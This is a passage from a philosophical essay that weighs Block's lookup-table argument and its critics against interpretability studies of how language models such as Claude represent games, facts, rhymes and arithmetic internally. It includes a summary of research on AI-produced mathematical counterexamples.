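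Dennett proposed redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without using a method whose demands grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block welcomed this as a concession, because it sets a condition on the inner processing, as psychologism says a definition must.

### Whether the list could be a mind in another form

McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, thinks people dismiss the list too quickly. He first objects that if a team of programmers writes all the replies, the judge is talking to them after a delay, and they should be disqualified like someone hiding in the machine. Block had compared his machine to a two-way radio, but noted that the programmers never hear the judge's questions. McDermott imagines actors who prepare answers to every possible next remark just before the judge makes it, then actors who work two remarks ahead, then three. He sees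 no point at which the judge stops talking to the actors.

He therefore produces the list in another way. Suppose a program models Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to converse as she would. It reads a remark, updates its store of beliefs, replies, and waits for the next remark. Another program could then convert it into Block's list in these steps:

1. For every possible first remark, work out what the model would reply and what it would believe afterwards.
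2. Starting from each of those results, do the same for every possible second remark.
3. Continue until the hour is up.
4. Delete the store of beliefs, because nothing will ever consult it again.

The replies are the same as before the conversion, and nobody had to write any of them. Optimizing compilers already make similar changes to ordinary programs to speed them up. McDermott finds no plausible point in the conversion at which the program stops being intelligent, so he concludes that we can't rule out that the list is intelligent too. He assumes that a program could model everything about a mind except perhaps conscious experience, and he admits that his argument won't persuade people who reject this assumption.

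Block began to answer this three decades earlier, in his footnote about the cosmic accident. How the list came about doesn't matter if the machine only looks things up. The conversion also removes anything that functions as a belief. At first, the model stores the fact that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb, and consults it whenever a question about him comes up. Changing that one entry to "Frank" would change all the relevant answers. In the finished list, "Herb" appears separately in a vast number of replies, and changing one of them leaves the others as they were.

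This also explains why someone can accept the argument from replacing neurons one at a time and still reject McDermott's. Replacing the neurons preserves the way the brain's parts affect one another, while McDermott's conversion preserves the program's replies but dismantles the organisation behind them. He says that after the conversion "we are in behaviorist heaven", where a belief is nothing more than a very long list of things the program would say. He and Block disagree about whether a belief could be only that.

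McDermott is more convincing when he warns against judging a machine by a diagram of its behaviour. We could draw *any* computer's behaviour during a one-hour test as an enormous tree. A few kilobytes of memory can be in more than 10<sup>17,000</sup> different states, so even a small, clever program may have a tree as large as Block's. We can call a machine stupid only if we know that it stores its replies one by one.

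### Whether conversation would expose the list

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that its use of language shows this and that its inner processes are irrelevant. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. He thinks the example even supports a form of behaviourism.

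If he is right, the list must fail somewhere in conversation. For example, the machine can't discuss this morning's news if the programmers finished its list last year. Block had considered this case and replied that a castaway who has heard no news for twenty-five years may still be intelligent. The programmers could also update the list, though that would be a great deal of work.

The list also runs out, so a judge who keeps talking after the hour is up will get no answer, while a person could carry on. Block replies that the programmers could prepare for a test of any given length, and that people run out too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. One can object that people stop because they tire or die, while the machine stops because of how it works. Block accepts this, because separating the mechanism that produces speech from the things that interfere with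 it requires a claim about what happens inside the person or machine.

Ben-Yami has a point about real tests, since a judge who asks about the news or goes on for longer than anyone planned has a good chance of exposing prepared answers. But for any length fixed in advance, a long enough list would give the same replies as a person, and we would still have reason to deny that it was thinking. Block therefore seems to be right about the definition.

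### Why a language model cannot be the list

According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026), a large language model has about 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they take up 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. Even if each reply took only one bit, the model couldn't store one for every ten-character string, such as "good night", because there are about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> of those. Yet it usually gives relevant answers to much longer messages that nobody has typed before.

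A full list for one ordinary sentence needs about 10<sup>143</sup> entries, but a language model has room for about 10<sup>13</sup> bits. It must therefore compress what it learns and apply it to new cases. It may still have memorized many passages, and may repeat them when a question is familiar, but it isn't Block's machine, which answers from a stored list.

Generalising is not yet understanding. ELIZA's short rules also handled sentences that Weizenbaum had never thought of, and it understood none of them.

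### An attempt to measure the difference

David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed in the 1990s that a machine should have to pass the Turing test with a program of reasonable size. Choi uses a similar idea to define a system's intelligence density as log *N* / *C*, where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce and *C* is the length of its full description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one barely helps to predict the other. A system *memorizes* if *C* has to grow with the number of outputs, and it *knows* a subject if *C* stays fixed while the number of outputs grows without limit.

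Multiplication is Choi's main example. A table of products needs 100 entries for one-digit numbers, 10,000 for two-digit numbers, and a hundred times as many for each further digit. The method children learn at school needs only the first table and some rules for carrying, about 800 bits, and it works for numbers of any length. Its density is about 6.6*n*/800 for *n*-digit numbers, which is just over 8 when *n* is 1,000 and keeps rising with *n*. The table's density falls towards zero, as does that of Block's list.

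Choi argues that Searle's rulebook can't be a list either, because there are infinitely many sums that someone could ask about in Chinese. Only finitely many sums are short enough for a judge to type in an hour, so a finite list could cover them, but it would be too large to exist. Choi is still right that any rulebook that could exist would have to contain methods for working out answers.

The definition separates lists from methods well, but it is less successful with intelligence. Consider a program that prints back whatever the user types. Its description is tiny, its outputs are unlimited, and one output doesn't help to predict another, so by Choi's criterion it *knows* how to copy. Choi concedes that a source of truly random symbols technically meets the criterion too, and relies on a requirement of correctness to rule out such cases. Arithmetic determines which answers are correct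 in multiplication, but for conversation Choi relies on an evaluator, which brings back the judge that Block's definition was meant to avoid.

Choi also claims to refute Searle's premise that syntax is not enough for semantics in cases where someone can specify which outputs are correct. The refutation depends on treating meaning there as the arrangement of operations that gives correct outputs. Searle would reply that the operator carries out such an arrangement and still doesn't know what the characters mean. Choi leaves understanding for later work, so Choi and Searle may disagree less than the claim suggests.

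### Whether a trained model only echoes its sources

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its cleverness might still belong to them, just as the brilliance of Jones's chess belonged to other players. One way to test this is to look for good answers from the model that nobody had given before. Mathematics suits this test because mathematicians can check an answer they didn't think of themselves.

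In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, a certain grid was close to the best possible. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the model's arrangements gain roughly one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and built for reasoning.

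The mathematicians disagreed about how original the proof was. It uses tools that number theorists have had for decades. Thomas Bloom said that in hindsight it was a natural generalization of the old construction, though "highly non-trivial". Tim Gowers was relieved to learn that the model had found a disproof. He could imagine a disproof coming from patience and trial and error, but thought a proof would have required deep insight. Arul Shankar thought the result showed that such models can have "original ingenious ideas".

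Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one set of coordinates into another by addition and multiplication. Roughly, the conjecture is that if such a map never sends two *nearby* points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place. The counterexample is a map that satisfies the condition but sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

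Anyone can check the counterexample with some algebra, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Finding it was much harder. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that more than a thousand unwanted terms have to cancel at once, so a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed. When Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude about the counterexample a couple of days after its discovery, Claude answered that none existed. This suggests the answer wasn't in Claude's training text, but the better evidence is that no mathematician knew of a counterexample before the discovery.

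Jones repeated moves that grandmasters had already played, whereas nobody had produced these results before the models did. The models learned their methods from other people's work, as every mathematician does. Akhil Mathew also contributed to the Jacobian result by prompting the question.

In principle, a stored list could contain a proof that nobody had discovered. McDermott points out that one of all the possible tables contains the answer to every mathematical question of interest to us. But such a table could come about only by a miracle, or if someone worked out the answers first. A real machine that produces a new and correct result is far more likely to have worked something out.

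Searle could accept all of this. His operator might carry out the model's calculations by hand and pass the counterexample under the door without knowing what a polynomial is. The new mathematics is strong evidence that the model doesn't just look up what others have thought, as Block's unintelligent machine does, but it doesn't answer Searle's argument, which already assumed perfect performance.

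## What language models do inside

Engineers decide what arithmetic a language model does, but training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, and nobody knows in advance how the trained model will work. So someone who agrees with Block that intelligence depends on inner processing can't judge a model by reading its program and has to look at what happens while it runs.

### From text to numbers

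A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. One common program splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model replaces each token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes some information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. The vector for "bat" may at first fit both the animal and the sports equipment, then fit only the equipment if "baseball" appeared earlier.

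After the last layer, the model computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary. A token's probability is exp(*s*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The hamburger was burnt, so he didn't", and the vocabulary contains only "eat", "pay" and "sing", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

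Training begins with random parameters. The training program gives the model some text, checks how probable the model made the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

Whoever wrote the half-page rulebook for the hamburger stories deliberately paired the character for "burnt" with the answer "He didn't." A language model's program, by contrast, contains nothing about food. It is a fairly short list of arithmetic steps, the same for every text, and whatever the model has learned about hamburgers is spread across parameters whose values no person chose. Its programmers never wrote a rule for answering questions about the stories, so they can't look one up to explain the model's answer.

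One guess is that a language model has only learned which words tend to follow which. For example, "dog" may follow "The best pet is a" more often than "cat" does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that this would make the model a real-world approximation of Block's machine. But they argue that the training task tells us little about how the model performs it. Someone who has to guess the last line of a detective novel could count how often the butler did it in other novels, or could work out who did it in this one.

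### A board that the model never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested this guess with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs and flip it. The researchers trained a small language model on written records of 20 million games made up of random legal moves, with each move written as one of sixty "words", such as "E6". The model was never given a board or the rules, but the next move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

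The model hadn't simply memorized the games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained a much smaller program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal vectors whether a given square was empty, black or white, using vectors recorded during many games. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, was wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A slightly more complicated probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information about the board came from training.

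A successful probe shows that a model's inner states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Li and colleagues therefore also used intervention, which means changing a model's inner states and observing the output. They altered the vectors until the probe's reading for a single disc, say the one on E6, changed from white to black. The written record of the game stayed the same, but the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

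Later studies strengthened this result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that a linear probe can find the board after all, if it is trained to predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game. They recovered the board's layout from them with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board.

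Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, were more doubtful. They retrained an Othello model to produce the whole board and found that its boards often had discs in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The model seems to have kept only as much of the board as it needed for its task. Even that was useful for other tasks. After further training, a model that had learned to predict moves could tell which colour had more discs 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for the same kind of network without the earlier training. This suggests that the model has a real but incomplete inner board, and not only a list of which moves tend to follow which.

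### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a model built for conversation rather than Othello. Their employer, Anthropic, was selling the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the time. A single unit in such a model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so looking at units one by one reveals little. They therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, often for something people can name, such as a city or a rhyme. They traced which features activate which others to form a hypothesis about how Claude reached an answer, then tested it by intervening in Claude itself.

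Researchers asked Claude to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", so Claude was not just repeating a memorized sentence. A more direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside these two steps. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found with a question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento", although the sentence still contained "Dallas".

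Nobody could make this exchange in Block's list, because it has no single entry for Texas. At least for this question, something in Claude played the role of the thought that Dallas is in Texas, because other steps depended on it and changing it changed the answer in a sensible way.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three languages appeared to share some groups of features, and 20 of the 27 features in those groups were active in all three. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English question, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. This result calls for some caution because the replacement features had to be about six times their normal strength. English also seems to be Claude's default, since the shared features have stronger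 direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

In Claude, much of the same machinery handles both English and Chinese, whereas Searle claimed that the man who memorizes the rulebook contains an English subsystem and a Chinese one that are not even remotely alike. Anyone who thinks Claude understands English will therefore find it hard to deny that it understands Chinese, though Searle would have said it understands neither.

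### A rhyme and a sum

There is evidence that a language model can plan ahead, even though it produces one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude tended to write a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time.

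Claude also correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that its last digit was 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

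The explanation is wrong, probably because Claude learned to explain sums from people's explanations but learned to add by a separate process that nobody taught it to describe. This doesn't mean that Claude can't add, since people can also be wrong about how they reached an answer. But it reveals a weakness in Turing's oral examination, because an examiner who asks a machine how it reached an answer may get a perfect account of how a person would have reached it.

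The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in places where nobody had asked for a sum. For example, it was active when Claude had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. Claude was using a small memorized addition table as part of a method that works in many settings.

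The researchers chose all of these examples because they worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the questions they try, and even then the tools capture only a small part of what happens inside the model. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. The experiments show that Claude can reach answers through structured intermediate steps, but they don't show how much of an ordinary conversation depends on such steps.

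### Concepts that models define but misapply

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can explain a concept can also use it. They named the failure to do so after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In their first example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, recognized that it didn't.

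Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and every haiku wrong. If someone defines a haiku correctly, we can be fairly sure they could also write one. This inference is safe for a machine only if the machine makes the same kinds of mistakes as people.

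The researchers asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had given a correct definition, the researchers tested it in three ways:

| Task | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
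| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% |
| Change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% |

The models also gave inconsistent answers. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to produce an example of a concept, or something that was not an example, and later asked the same model to classify what it had written. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about a third of the time, compared with only about 1.5 per cent for o3-mini, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. o3-mini was much less consistent on another test, in which models wrote new questions, answered them and then graded the answers. In one case from that test, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

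These results would be more convincing with a human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues relied on examples to argue that nobody who understood the concepts would make such mistakes, but some students recite definitions they can't apply. The seven models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. Still, the results are good evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign of understanding in a machine than in a person.

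When a model fails a test, it isn't always obvious which concept it lacks. Keller and Eisenmann describe a test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Asked what the person believes is inside, GPT-3.5 correctly answered chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 still answered chocolate, although the person could now see the popcorn. This error could come from misunderstanding belief or from failing to infer that the person can see inside the bag. In 2025 Pi and colleagues found that models avoided many such errors if the story spelled out that people can see into a transparent bag. The models may therefore have understood beliefs better than transparent bags, which would not be surprising, since they learned about both only from text.

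### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be because he knew that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained why they do, with a law that also covers falling objects. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 10 million sequences of planets' positions in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, where 1 is an exact match.

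They then gave the network some examples of the force on a planet, trained it to predict the rest, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. According to Newton, the force is proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. The other four samples each gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, so the task was possible.

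Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on three chatbots: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for only ten, and had to fill in the missing forces. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the chatbots that the numbers were forces, so the chatbots had to recognize this before they could apply any physics they had learned.

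In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, the transformer's internal representation of a circular orbit was a blurry cloud, so it couldn't measure the distances needed to calculate a force.

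Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain coordinates, added some noise during training to stop small errors from building up, and varied how many past positions a network could use. Newton's law needs only two. If a planet is at **r**<sub>1</sub> now and was at **r**<sub>0</sub> a short time Δ*t* ago, its next position is approximately

2**r**<sub>1</sub> − **r**<sub>0</sub> + **a**(Δ*t*)<sup>2</sup>

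The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The acceleration **a**, which depends on the force, bends the path towards the sun.

When the network could use only two of the planet's positions, it learned something like Newton's method, and a probe could recover the force from its inner states almost perfectly, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.999. When it could use a hundred, it learned something like Kepler's method. A probe then recovered the force less accurately, at about 0.9, but could recover the dimensions of the planet's ellipse at about 0.998. The network with the longer memory also made better predictions, since fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

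This weakens the inference from "no Newtonian forces inside" to "nothing but tricks inside", though it doesn't show that the transformer in the original experiment contained ellipses. Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without a law of gravity. Probing is also limited, because a researcher who probes only for forces will miss an ellipse. Vafa himself, in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), called the world models of the language models of the time "lacking", but expected that measuring them would help researchers improve them.

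### Grades of understanding

Claude can work out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but another model from about the same time can explain a rhyme scheme and then fail to rhyme. Beckmann and Queloz think we should expect this mix of success and failure and stop looking for a single verdict on whether models understand. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three grades of understanding.

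The lowest grade is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different appearances of one thing. Their example is a feature that researchers at Anthropic found in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for text that named the Golden Gate Bridge or called it "the colored bridge in SF", for text about the bridge in another language, and for a picture of it. Other bridges activated it only weakly. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge.

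The next grade is understanding of the state of the world, in which a model connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes. The path from Dallas to Texas and the inner Othello board seem to belong here. A model reaches the highest grade, principled understanding, when it replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them.

The evidence for this third grade includes grokking, which a researcher discovered after accidentally leaving a training run going. For a long time, the network seemed only to memorize its training examples and failed on new ones. Then it suddenly began to get the new ones right. A network's inner workings usually become simpler when this happens, as one would expect if a compact method has replaced a long list of memorized examples.

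According to Beckmann and Queloz, the higher grades don't replace cruder mechanisms. A model may use a principle for one question, a memorized phrase for the next, and both at once for a third, as Claude did when a shortcut operated alongside the two steps to Austin. We should therefore ask which mechanism produced a given answer. This is a sensible way to handle the conflicting evidence, because a failure at rhyming then doesn't count against a success at geography. But it assumes that understanding consists of inner connections. Someone might object that connections have to be grasped, and that a diagram of a railway network contains every connection without understanding any of them. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that nothing in the diagram uses the connections, whereas the model uses its features to produce answers.

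### A sceptic and a defender

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers still lack good ways to measure machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans couldn't answer when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was relying on the questioner to relax slightly when he reached the right number of taps.

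People are especially easy to fool when the answers come in words. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and warn that better performance may only strengthen the illusion. This is a good reason to look inside models, but people can still misread what they find there, because they choose which features to call "Texas" and which to describe as planning. The best protection is an intervention whose result doesn't depend on the label. Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" by replacing a group of features, and that result stands whatever we call those features.

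The writer Andy Masley reaches the opposite conclusion from Mitchell. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that current models have the qualities necessary and sufficient for both. He doesn't claim that they have experiences or minds like ours. He points out that we say a forklift lifts things, although only people and animals used to do that, and he thinks we can talk about machines thinking in the same way.

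Mitchell and Masley agree that models work differently from people, so much of their disagreement is about whether to use the same words for both. Masley thinks the choice matters because people who deny that AI can "really think" then conclude that it can't plan or discover anything new. He is right that this doesn't follow, since Claude chose a rhyme before it wrote the line, whether or not we call that thinking. His comparison to a forklift is less persuasive. A forklift lifts a crate if the crate goes up, whatever is happening inside the forklift. Masley's critics, and anyone who thinks a model's inner states are worth examining, believe that understanding depends partly on what happens inside.

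### The man does the arithmetic

Searle would probably have answered all this research by saying that the man in the room could do everything the model does if he had the parameters, the list of tokens and instructions in English for multiplying and adding. With 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, each token takes roughly 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> steps of arithmetic, so at one step a second he would need more than 60,000 years to produce "Austin". Searle would have said that the time makes no difference. A researcher could identify some of the numbers in the man's papers as the Texas features. If she passed him a note telling him to replace them with certain other numbers, he would produce "Sacramento" instead, without knowing that he had written about a city or that the answer had changed.

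This applies Searle's argument correctly, and no discovery about features can refute it, because the argument covers any formal principles, including those researchers have found in Claude. If he was right that understanding depends on consciousness or on the causal powers of brains, even a complete map of the model's inner workings would not show whether it understood anything.

But supporters of the systems reply never expected the man to understand Chinese. They just couldn't say what in the room did, other than the whole system. They can now point to specific processes in language models that connect Dallas with Texas, or the end of one line with the end of the next. Searle would call these processes more symbol manipulation. Functionalists think that the right organisation *is* understanding, so they would treat the processes as direct evidence of it. If models couldn't apply any of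 the concepts they defined, functionalists would have to conclude that the organisation was missing. Neither finding would give Searle a reason to change his mind.

The evidence should matter most to people who dismiss language models as stored lists or word counts, because that is a claim about what happens inside, and it has turned out to be wrong for several models. A strict behaviourist can ignore the probes and judge the models only by their answers, including failures such as poems that don't rhyme.

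The research is also relevant, though less so, to people who believe that meaning requires a causal link to the world. The path from "Dallas" to "Austin" connects one part of the model with another, and a network that learned only from text in which everyone had swapped "left" and "right" could have equally orderly features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is more relevant to them because photographs of the bridge also activate it, so its link to the bridge doesn't depend only on what people have written.
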